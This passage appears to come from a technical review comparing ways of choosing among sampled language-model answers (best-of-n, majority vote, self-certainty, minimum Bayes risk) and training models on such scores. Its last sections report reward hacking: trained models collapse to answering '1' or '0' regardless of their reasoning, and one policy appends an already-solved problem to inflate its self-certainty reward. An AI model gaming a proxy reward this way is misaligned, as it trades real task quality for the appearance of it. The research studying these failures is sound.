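Kang and colleagues plotted self-certainty for correct and incorrect responses to MATH problems at the second-highest difficulty level. In the preprint, they describe both distributions as approximately normal, with a higher mean for correct responses. In the published version, they say only that the two groups center on different values and taper off smoothly on both sides. Both descriptions imply that self-certainty carries some information about correctness, but neither gives the ratio of the spreads.

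The plot also combines responses to many questions, while the selector only compares responses to the same question. Kang and colleagues found that average self-certainty falls as questions get harder, for correct and incorrect responses alike. Easy questions therefore add many correct responses with high scores to the plot, and hard questions add many incorrect responses with low scores. This can separate correct from incorrect responses in the plot even if self-certainty is useless for choosing among responses to any single question.

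Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are right, and still not help a selector choose among responses to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time, always with confidence 0.95, and hard ones 5% of the time, always with confidence 0.05. All responses to the same question therefore have the same score.

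To measure what selection needs, Taubenfeld and colleagues took pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and counted how often the correct one had the higher confidence. A coin toss would give 50%. They tested four measures on nine open models and four benchmarks:

| Confidence measure | Correct response ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 52.2% |
| Model states a number from 0 to 100 | 56.1% |
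| Average probability of the tokens written | 59.0% |
| Probability of "1" when asked if the response is correct | 62.3% |

All four were only slightly better than chance. The stated 0 or 1 was the best calibrated of the four but the worst at ranking responses to the same question.

Selection by confidence can look weak even when the confidence score is well calibrated. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activations just before it gave its answer, to predict whether that answer was correct. They tested the probe on factual questions with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B.

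The probe's estimates matched actual accuracy much better than the models' stated confidence did. But for responses to the same question, the probability that a correct one outscored an incorrect one was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. The probe was mostly detecting which questions the model could answer. With up to 32 samples, when Xi and colleagues returned the response with the highest probe score, accuracy was close to that of majority vote and far below coverage.

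The probe was trained on labeled answers to 10,000 questions, so it is closer to a small reward model than to self-certainty. Factual questions also differ from mathematics. Still, the result shows that clear separation across a benchmark can coexist with weak separation within each question.

At a rate of 0.65, selection helps at first. For a policy that is right 30% of the time, choosing between two samples raises accuracy to 36.3%. But this rate also makes a later decline more likely to matter. If scores are normally distributed and the standard deviation of wrong scores is 1.2 times that of correct ones, the scale at which wrong responses take over, n*, is about 90 samples, and accuracy peaks before that. If the ratio is 1.1, n* is about 13 million.

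A difference in spread of 10 percentage points can therefore determine whether a decline starts within 100 samples or only after millions. The rising averages at n = 64 show that any declines on individual questions were smaller than the gains on others, but they don't show which case applies to self-certainty. Finding out would require measuring the spread within each question and extending the curves to thousands of samples.

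### Confidence-weighted voting with more samples

Other studies have mostly used confidence to adjust a vote. In confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), Taubenfeld and colleagues give a response with confidence c a weight proportional to exp(c/T). T is a temperature, separate from the sampling temperature, that they tune for each model. A very high T gives majority vote, and a T near zero selects the single most confident response, so T serves much the same purpose as p in Borda voting.

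With the best of the four confidence measures, CISC with 10 samples was as accurate as majority vote with 18.6 samples on average. This probably understates the difference, because Taubenfeld and colleagues recorded 31 samples whenever majority vote needed more than 30. A confidence measure that ranks only 62% of pairs correctly can still be useful in a vote, because small differences in weight add up over many samples.

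As n grew from 5 to 10, the relative gain in accuracy over a majority vote with the same number of samples shrank from 1.6% to 1.1%. The other three measures showed the same trend. At these sizes, part of the benefit is that confidence settles close votes with fewer samples, and majority vote partly catches up as n grows.

In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a larger n with a method called DeepConf. They generated 4,096 responses per problem from each of five open reasoning models, then repeatedly drew 512 and applied different voting rules. One of their measures averages confidence over a whole response. They treat this as self-certainty, although it uses only the most likely tokens at each position.

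Weighting each vote by this average made almost no difference. Over 23 combinations of model and benchmark, mean accuracy was 83.0% with and without the weights. Keeping only the most confident 10% of responses before voting had much larger effects, in both directions:

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote of 512 | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 84.3% |
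| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 74.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 80.3% |
| Average of all 23 | 83.0% | 83.9% |

Filtering raised accuracy in 13 of the 23 combinations, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in three. The test includes only 30 problems from HMMT 2025, a student mathematics competition, so the largest gain and the largest loss each come from about four problems. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 repeated draws, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few problems.

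Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to cases where confidence is concentrated on an incorrect answer. For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, the correct answer must have won the vote among all 512 responses but often lost it among the most confident 51. More samples wouldn't fix this, because the filtered vote converges on the most common answer among the policy's most confident tenth of responses. Like a plain vote, it can therefore get the same question wrong every time.

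The filter also limits how strongly confidence affects the result. Keeping the top 10% makes each of those responses ten times as likely to be drawn, which corresponds to a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, before the vote. That divergence is about the same as for best-of-n with 26 samples, and it stays the same as n grows. The results at n = 512 therefore give little evidence of what would happen if the selector returned the single most confident of 512 responses.

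Measuring confidence over part of a response worked slightly better than averaging it over the whole. Fu and colleagues argue that, in a full average, a long confident passage can hide a short uncertain one where the reasoning goes wrong. Filtering by the least confident stretch of each response gave a mean accuracy of 84.4%, and filtering by the last 2,048 tokens gave 84.5%, compared with 83.9% for the full average. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, filtering by the last 2,048 tokens reached 99.9%, up from 97.0% for majority vote, a gain of about one problem.

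The filter also needs enough samples for the remaining votes to give a reliable answer. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested DeepConf-style rules with 128 responses per question. Most of the rules barely changed the majority-vote result, and the 10% filter did worse. At that size, the filter leaves only about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, so each confident mistake carries about four times the weight.

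Confidence may also become less informative as models reason more. Althoubi cites work finding that step-by-step reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones. If this also holds among responses to the same question, correct responses would have a smaller advantage in mean self-certainty, and a decline could begin at a smaller n.

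## The methods compared on the same samples

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare because the policies, prompts and questions differ. When several selectors choose from the same stored responses, they all have the same coverage and answer frequencies, so any difference in accuracy comes from the selectors.

### Early comparisons on mathematics

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems from a model fine-tuned from GPT-4. With all 1,860 samples, a process reward model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, an outcome reward model for 72.4%, and majority vote for 69.6%. The process reward model was the most accurate at every n, and its lead grew with n. It was trained on about 800,000 human judgments of single steps in mathematics solutions, so the test problems were very similar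 to its training data.

Brown and colleagues found no such lead. They used ArmoRM, a general reward model with 8 billion parameters, on samples from Llama-3 models. Best-of-n, majority vote and reward-weighted vote all flattened within a few hundred samples. Yano and colleagues tested newer reward models on the same stored samples, and selection with them was still improving slightly at 8,192 samples. ArmoRM may therefore be part of the reason for the early plateau. But the averages Yano and colleagues report also include much weaker policies, whose correct responses often appear only at large n.

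The weighted vote, usually called weighted best-of-n, adds up the reward scores of all responses with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute with Open Models*, Beeching, Tunstall and Rush (2024) tested it with a process reward model on up to 256 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It did better than plain best-of-n, especially at larger n. With weighting, a single overrated wrong response can beat a more common answer only if its score exceeds that answer's total. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from weighting, perhaps because their process reward model overrated fewer wrong responses.

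### Majority of the Bests

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) points out that best-of-n often gives a different answer when repeated with new samples. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being right. If the correct answer is the most common result of best-of-n, one could find it by repeating best-of-n many times and taking a vote over the winners.

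New samples for each repetition would cost too much, so the method reuses the ones it has:

1. Draw N responses and score each with the reward model.
2. Pick m of them at random, allowing repeats, and keep the answer of the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat the second step thousands of times and return the most common answer.

The repetition requires no further responses or reward scores. It isn't even necessary, because the winning probabilities have an exact formula. The response at rank r (with rank 1 for the highest score) wins when none of the m picks ranks above it and at least one pick is that response. This has probability

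((N − r + 1)/N)^m − ((N − r)/N)^m.

The method is therefore a vote weighted by rank. In the earlier example, six responses gave the answers 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50, from highest to lowest score. With m = 2, they get 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 of every 36 votes, so the correct answer, 64, wins with 16. At larger N, the weights are close to those of Borda voting with an exponent of m − 1.

The value of m determines how much the reward model counts. At m = 1, the method is majority vote. At m = N, the top-scored response appears in about 63% of the subsets and wins each of those, so the result matches best-of-n. Rakhsha and colleagues either use the square root of N or choose m automatically, by finding where the distribution of winners changes least from one candidate m to the next. Both came close to the best m in their tests. With N = 128 and m = 11, the top-scored response gets 8% of the votes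 and the top 13 together get 69%.

They tested the method on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, with three small policies and two reward models, ArmoRM and the 3-billion-parameter GRM. This gave 30 combinations. At N = 128, the version with automatic m beat majority vote in all 30. It beat best-of-n in 23, tied in two and lost in five, never by more than 0.9 points. (The paper's abstract counts the ties as improvements and reports 25.) These are some of the results:

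| Benchmark | Policy | Reward model | Majority vote | Best-of-n | Weighted best-of-n | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | ArmoRM | 60.65% | 51.55% | 62.90% | 62.90% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-9B | GRM | 52.90% | 54.95% | 56.15% | 57.45% |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | Gemma-2-9B | ArmoRM | 43.40% | 56.60% | 45.45% | 58.05% |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | Llama-3.1-8B | GRM | 50.25% | 53.05% | 49.75% | 60.75% |
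| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | ArmoRM | 80.40% | 83.85% | 81.10% | 83.85% |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | GRM | 75.75% | 78.05% | 36.35% | 78.45% |

Differences of a point or two in the table could be due to chance. Rakhsha and colleagues give standard errors of about one point, but they treat four runs on the same 500 questions as independent, so the standard error for new questions could be up to twice as large.

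Weighted best-of-n performed very poorly on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, likely because of negative reward scores. The method adds up the scores of responses that give the same answer, so an answer that appears 60 times with a score of −1 each time totals −60 and loses to an answer that appears once with a score of −3. Majority of the Bests avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

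Like majority vote, Majority of the Bests can miss a rare correct answer. Rakhsha and colleagues found that using m samples instead of N reduces accuracy most on questions where the reward model is accurate but the policy is weak. Best-of-n can select a single correct response among 128, but in Majority of the Bests with m = 11, that response gets at most 8% of the votes. The method gained most over best-of-n where the policy and the reward model were both good enough to make the correct answer the most common winner, but not good enough to make best-of-n reliable.

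Voting over the winners also wouldn't prevent a decline at very large N if wrong responses have the highest scores, because they win more of the subsets as m grows. But if m is the square root of N, each winner among 10,000 samples is the best of only 100, so the decline should start at a much larger N.

### Minimum Bayes risk against best-of-n on instructions

On open-ended instructions, MBR is the main alternative to best-of-n that uses agreement among samples. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* compares the two using the same judges, which are language models that can grade a response alone or against a reference answer. Best-of-n grades each response alone, while MBR grades it against each of the other samples and averages the grades. Ordinary reward models can't take a reference, so the paper's main comparison leaves them out.

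The experiment used five Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 30 candidates per prompt and six judges. GPT-4o then graded the selected responses from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. MBR scored higher than best-of-n in all 30 combinations of judge and policy. The average gains over greedy decoding were:

| Judge | Best-of-n | MBR |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2, 7 billion parameters | +0.13 | +0.28 |
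| Prometheus-2, 8×7 billion | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| JudgeLM, 33 billion | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | +0.06 | +0.41 |

The paper suggests two explanations. Judges may be worse at grading without a reference, and averaging over many comparisons may cancel some of their mistakes. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because MBR grades each candidate against every sample while best-of-n grades it only once. A fairer test would also average about 30 grades per candidate for best-of-n. Prometheus gives whole-number grades from 1 to 5, so several of the 30 candidates probably tie for the top grade under best-of-n. Averaging would break most of those ties even if references added nothing.

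Both methods improved up to about 20 candidates and then leveled off on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with Llama-2-70B as the policy and the smaller Prometheus model as the judge. The test used at most 30 candidates, sampled at a low temperature, which is too few to tell whether either method would eventually decline.

MBR's advantage over best-of-n depended on the judge. Over the five policies, MBR with Prometheus raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.6 points over greedy decoding, compared with 1.7 points for best-of-n with Prometheus. MBR with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, raised it by only 1.3 points. *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) found the same order using a reward model instead of a judge, with best-of-n scoring above MBR without the reward model but below MBR with it. That paper used a second reward model as a proxy for true quality,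 so biases common to both reward models could have affected the result.

*Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) also describes how to build a reward model into the similarity score. MBR's lead over best-of-n on instructions therefore supports combining agreement with a learned scorer, but doesn't show that agreement alone is enough.

### Selection by the policy's own checks

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used the policy itself as the scorer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote 200 responses to each question and checked each response up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the response as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged the answer right or wrong. A response's score was the share of checks that judged it right. If the top three scores were within five percentage points of each other and the answers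 differed, the model compared the leading responses in pairs, 100 times per pair.

The numbers of correct answers were:

| Benchmark | Questions | One sample | Vote, n = 200 | Vote, n = 1,000 | Own checks, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 |

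Each figure comes from a single run, and the AIME set has only 15 questions, so chance could explain a lead there much more easily than the 22-question lead on LiveBench Reasoning. On both benchmarks, accuracy with the model's own checks kept rising with more samples after the accuracy of voting had leveled off. On AIME, a vote over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than a vote over 50.

One AIME problem shows how large the difference between the methods can be. The correct answer, 601, appeared once in 200 responses, while the wrong answer 1 appeared 124 times, so majority vote picks 1. The correct response scored 98%, and no response with the answer 1 scored above 36%.

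Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose with n on questions with at least one correct response. They had expected extra responses to make the checks less accurate, because there are more mistakes to rule out. They suggest this happened because a larger sample is more likely to include a well-written correct solution, which is easier to verify. In Yano and colleagues' terms, correct responses had the stronger upper tail, at least up to 200 samples.

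Many candidates can score near the top. On MATH, the three highest scores averaged nearly 90%, and without the pairwise comparisons the checks got 457 problems right, three fewer than the vote. On the LiveBench Olympiad questions, the checks got one fewer question right than the vote even with the comparisons (22.7% versus 25.0%). Zhao and colleagues estimated that the checks cost about $650 per question, or $200 if a cheaper first round removes weak candidates.

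The gains were smaller with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model. Selecting answers with the model's own checks got 445 MATH problems right, compared with 440 for the vote, and the two methods tied on LiveBench Reasoning. On LiveBench Math, the vote did slightly worse than a single sample, with 92 correct answers instead of 96.

Self-checking can fail completely with a very small model. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, scoring each answer by the probability the model assigned to it being true. The scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The check was much simpler than the one Zhao and colleagues used, so the model's size may not be the only reason.

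Sakai and colleagues had more success using agreement among the samples. They split 128 samples into 16 groups of eight, and each group votes for its most common answer. A group whose samples disagree passes part of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. This method reached 42.2% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for a simple vote of the 16 groups. The simple vote counted ties as wrong and ignored how clear each group's majority was, so a direct vote over all 128 samples might close part of the gap.

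### Self-certainty beyond 64 samples

No published experiment seems to compare self-certainty with a strong reward model on the same samples at n above 64. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests self-certainty on 256 responses per question, without a reward model. Even with that many samples, returning the response with the highest self-certainty was still less accurate (73.85%) than using self-certainty to weight votes (79.63%).

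Two studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, so their results can be roughly compared. Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty was 6.7 points behind majority vote at n = 64. Rakhsha and colleagues found that best-of-n at n = 128 was behind majority vote by 9.1 points with ArmoRM, 4.0 with GRM, and 6.2 with a newer Skywork reward model. The prompts and problem sets differ, but self-certainty doesn't look clearly worse than these reward models in this comparison.

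### Why the order changes

The effect of the reward model's quality is the easiest to see, because Rakhsha and colleagues scored the same samples with different reward models. On chemistry questions answered by Qwen2.5-3B, majority vote got 52.5%, while best-of-n got 48.1% with ArmoRM, 49.0% with GRM and 57.7% with the Skywork model. A newer reward model isn't always better, though. On GSM8K problems answered by Llama-3.1-8B, majority vote got 88.2%, while best-of-n got 89.0% with ArmoRM and only 85.2% with the Skywork model.

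The result also depends on the policy, and not only on how strong it is. With ArmoRM on the chemistry questions, best-of-n beat the vote by 13 points for Gemma-2-9B but trailed it by half a point for Llama and by more than four for Qwen. Gemma had by far the lowest vote accuracy of the three. A reward model can help most when correct responses are fairly common but one wrong answer is even more common.

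Task type explains some of the remaining differences. Best-of-n beat majority vote in 20 of the 30 main combinations. It won all six on CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice, but only one of six on MATH-500. These two results fit Lewkowycz and colleagues' view that voting works well when wrong answers are spread across many values. But best-of-n also won five of six on GSM8K, where wrong answers can vary as freely as on MATH-500.

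More samples mostly widen the existing gaps between methods. Once the vote has settled, more samples hardly change it, while the reward model's choice keeps moving toward the responses it scores highest. The reward model's lead grows if these responses are mostly correct, as with the process model of Lightman and colleagues, but it falls further behind if they are mostly wrong, as the outcome reward model of Kang and colleagues did on Python programs between 8 and 64 samples.

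| Selector | Task | Range of n | Shape of the curve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, process reward model | MATH | up to 1,860 | rises, with a growing lead over the vote | Lightman and colleagues |
| Best-of-n and majority vote | MATH, GSM8K | up to 10,000 | both flatten within a few hundred samples | Brown and colleagues |
| Weighted best-of-n | MATH-500 | up to 256 | rises further than plain best-of-n | Beeching and colleagues |
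| Best-of-n, outcome reward model | output of Python programs | 8 to 64 | falls, and stays below a single sample | Kang and colleagues |
| Self-certainty | MATH | up to 64 | rises, with shrinking gains | Kang and colleagues |
| Majority of the Bests | GSM8K, MMLU-Pro chemistry | up to 128 | stays above the vote and best-of-n | Rakhsha and colleagues |
| MBR and best-of-n, same judge | open-ended instructions | up to 30 | both flatten at about 20, MBR higher | *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* |
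| Majority vote | AIME 2024 | up to 10,000 | flat from about 50 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Policy's own checks | AIME 2024, LiveBench Reasoning | up to 200 | still rising | Zhao and colleagues |

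## Whether a curve that does not fall shows weak selection

A flat quality curve has three possible explanations. Even the highest-scoring responses may be good, in which case stronger selection would do no harm. The selection may be too weak, because some bad responses would outscore every good one but are so rare that none has been sampled. Or the selector may already return the highest-scoring answer to every question, and the average hides the losses because that answer is right on some questions and wrong on others.

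All three can produce the same average curve, but they predict different results elsewhere:

| Explanation | Many more samples | Accuracy on single questions | Training the policy on the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe score | no decline | few losses | quality improves and stays high |
| Weak selection | a decline, if pressure keeps growing | few losses so far | quality eventually falls |
| Hidden losses | no change | large gains and large losses | the same gains and losses, if the score stays fixed |

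More than one explanation can hold for the same selector. Its score can reward common mistakes, which causes hidden losses, and can also have rare flaws that the selector is too weak to find.

### How much pressure each selector applies

If weak selection explains the plateaus, the selectors with flat curves should apply less pressure than best-of-n with a reward model. The selectors' definitions are enough to check this, so the figures below are calculated, not measured.

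With unlimited samples, majority vote always returns the policy's most common answer. Suppose this answer has probability p, and the selector picks at random among the responses that give it. Each of those responses becomes 1/p times as likely as before, and all others drop to zero. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, or −ln p. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it soon moves the policy further:

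| Probability of the most common answer | KL of an unlimited vote | Smallest n at which best-of-n exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 nats | 2 |
| 70% | 0.36 nats | 3 |
| 40% | 0.92 nats | 6 |
| 20% | 1.61 nats | 13 |
| 10% | 2.30 nats | 27 |
| 5% | 3.00 nats | 54 |

If the most common answer has a probability of 40%, a vote among a million samples applies less selection pressure than best-of-6, which has a KL divergence of 0.96 nats. On a question with four options, the most common answer has a probability of at least 25%, so the vote's KL divergence cannot exceed 1.39 nats, just below that of best-of-10.

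Borda voting with a fixed exponent has the same kind of limit, because it also converges to one answer. If an answer with a probability of 30% wins because its responses are more confident, the KL divergence is 1.20 nats.

Self-certainty selection has no such limit. Without ties, it follows the best-of-n formula and reaches 4.55 nats at n = 256.

MBR with a fixed set of references also gives each candidate a fixed score and returns the highest-scoring one, so the same formula applies. With 1,000 candidates, the pressure is 5.91 nats. When the same samples serve as candidates and references, the scores change from one draw to the next, and the formula gives an upper limit. No selector can exceed this limit with n independent samples, because the chance of returning a certain kind of response can't be higher than the chance that at least one sample is of that kind.

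Limited pressure can therefore explain why majority vote plateaus, but not why self-certainty and MBR do. Kang and colleagues' experiments support this for self-certainty. All their score-based selectors chose from the same 64 samples and so applied about the same pressure. Between 8 and 64 samples, accuracy fell with an outcome reward model on Python programs and with perplexity on MATH, but rose with self-certainty on both, a difference that must come from the scores.

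As discussed earlier, self-certainty may still have flaws that appear only beyond 64 samples.

MBR scores often have an upper bound, for instance when the utility metric runs from 0 to 1. The framework of Yano and colleagues, developed for reward models, also covers bounded scores. Suppose that, with a fixed set of references, correct responses can score at most 0.80 and wrong ones at most 0.82. With enough candidates, MBR would almost always return a wrong response, even if correct ones score higher on average.

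A curve can also be flat because the score is unrelated to quality. Picking one of 10,000 responses by an arbitrary fixed rule applies 8.21 nats of selection pressure, but average accuracy over many questions should stay about the same.

### Whether KL is the right measure

Majority vote may not seem weak, because once it settles on an answer, no other answer would get more votes. It has then fully maximized its own score, while a reward model's top score usually keeps rising each time n doubles.

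The objection is correct that a small KL divergence can come with a large change in accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy is right 45% of the time. A majority vote over unlimited samples moves the policy by only −ln 0.55, or 0.60 nats, but accuracy falls to zero. A reward model could move the policy by 3 nats on the same question and leave accuracy unchanged.

KL is still useful because it indicates which rare mistakes a selector could make frequent. If the most common answer has a probability of 40%, a vote over unlimited samples makes any response at most 2.5 times as likely, so a kind of response that the policy writes once in 1,000 samples will appear at most once in 400 selected ones. Best-of-1,000 could select that kind of response 63% of the time if the score favors it.

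Low selection pressure protects majority vote only against rare mistakes, so losses hidden by the average explain its plateau better than weak selection does. Its score is already at its maximum, more samples change nothing, and Bahuguna's results show losses on individual questions. Self-certainty and MBR have not reached such a maximum, though their averages could also hide losses.

Drawing more samples from a fixed policy can't show the effect of selecting more strongly for agreement, because the vote can't increase agreement any further. Seeing that effect requires a method such as training, which changes the policy so that its responses agree more.

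### Training on the majority vote

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, and each response receives a reward. A small update to the model's weights then makes high-reward responses more likely. The next round samples from the updated model, so the changes add up. Most methods also subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point.

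When majority vote is the reward, the training program treats the most common answer as correct, so no one has to know the right answer. A response gets 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied this to the unlabeled test questions themselves. Each round drew 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, were:

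| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (another mathematics competition) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |

These are accuracies for single responses. They improved on all three mathematics benchmarks, but fell slightly on GPQA.

Training can also raise a model's accuracy above that of the vote it started from. On AMC, a smaller model's single-response accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its original 16-sample vote. Selection from a fixed policy can't do this, because its accuracy converges to the modal-hit rate as n grows. Training changes the policy, and practice on one question can help with another.

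Part of the gain probably came from finishing responses properly. The smaller model initially solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, so a lack of mathematical ability is unlikely to be the main reason it failed the easy problems. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, its responses averaged 624 tokens and its accuracy was 71.2%.

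Zuo and colleagues give another reason the training works even when the vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the vote initially gave the right answer to only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were the same as they would have been with the true answers. When the vote was wrong, the wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the voted answer either, so they correctly got a reward of 0.

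The 92% reward accuracy makes the reward look better than it is, because most rewards on a question can be right even when training favors a wrong answer. Suppose that 11 of 64 responses give the winning wrong answer, 3 give the correct one, and the other 50 give various other wrong answers. Those 50 correctly get a reward of 0, so 78% of the rewards are right. But only the 11 responses with the winning wrong answer get positive rewards, so the update makes that answer more likely.

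*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on the vote drives the probability of the policy's most common answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and so gains a larger share of the vote from round to round. A large vote already causes the same loss on a fixed policy, but training also makes single responses wrong.

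### The collapse to one answer

Longer training on larger datasets can cause a worse failure. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with 16 problems per update and 32 responses per problem. They tested it on separate problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

With each training set, accuracy had roughly doubled by its peak. On MATH and older AIME problems, training on the vote worked about as well as training on the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy at first rose just as quickly, but it peaked at around 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. Training on the correct answers kept improving the model beyond that point.

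By update 1,200, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. When this collapse happened, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model rose suddenly. This is a clear case of overoptimization, because the proxy score reached its maximum as true quality fell.

The model can collapse because the reward depends only on whether responses to the same question agree, so answering 1 to every question earns full reward. A constant answer raises the reward little on easy questions, where the responses already agree, but much more on hard ones, where the most common answer may have only a small share of the samples. This fits with the model collapsing sooner on the harder dataset. On MATH, it collapsed only after more than two passes through the data, or about 1,500 updates.

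The KL penalty was too small to prevent this. Shafayat and colleagues set it at 0.001 per nat, so moving 100 nats from the starting model lowers the reward by only 0.1. If responses to a hard question agree 20% of the time, switching to a constant answer raises the reward by about 0.8.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a follow-up, shows that the final answer can collapse while the reasoning stays largely intact. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with the vote as its reward. At update 846, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Both responses earned full reward because all the other responses also ended in 0.

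Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small labeled set. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough, because accuracy on the different test sets peaked at nearly the same time.
- They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model didn't collapse in three passes through this subset, which is about as many updates as one pass through the full set.
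- They took the vote once, from the starting model, and kept those answers as fixed labels. Training was stable and about as effective as with labels that changed during training.

The last result comes closest to selection, because the score stays fixed while the policy learns to maximize it. The policy scores highest on each training question by always giving the starting model's most common answer, which is also what a vote over unlimited samples returns. The hidden-losses explanation therefore predicts that training will reproduce the vote's gains and losses without declining further, which fits the stable curve.

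When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30-question AIME 2024 test set, it converged on one answer for nearly every question, and accuracy leveled off without collapsing. They suggest that learning stops once all the responses to a question agree, because they then get the same reward. With thousands of new questions, the model continues to see some on which it can increase its reward by answering more consistently.

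Later work mostly tries to make the labels more reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a tool to check answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the agreement meets strict criteria, and uses negative labels to rule out some answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the vote throws away information about how common the other answers were.

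Researchers still lack a general account of when the majority vote is a safe reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the conditions for training without labels unsettled, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no formal framework for judging when these pseudo-labels are reliable.

### Training on self-certainty

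Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the only reward, in a method called Intuitor. Their models answered each MATH training problem seven times. Responses with above-average self-certainty for that problem became more likely, and the others less likely. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
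|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty was slightly less effective than the other two rewards on mathematics but clearly better on the two programming benchmarks, although the model had trained only on mathematics. It scores the whole response, while the other rewards depend only on the final answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that scoring the whole response leads to more detailed reasoning, which carries over to other tasks.

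They also compared two ways to compute the reward. In one, the starting model scored every response throughout training. In the other, the current version of the policy scored its own responses. With the fixed scorer, accuracy collapsed near update 100. The policy had learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers.

A policy can raise its self-certainty by adding easy text, because self-certainty is an average over tokens. Suppose a 400-token answer averages 16, and the policy adds 400 tokens of easy text that average 20. The whole response now averages 18, although the answer to the question is no better. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) likewise warns that a wrong response can receive a higher reward than a correct one.

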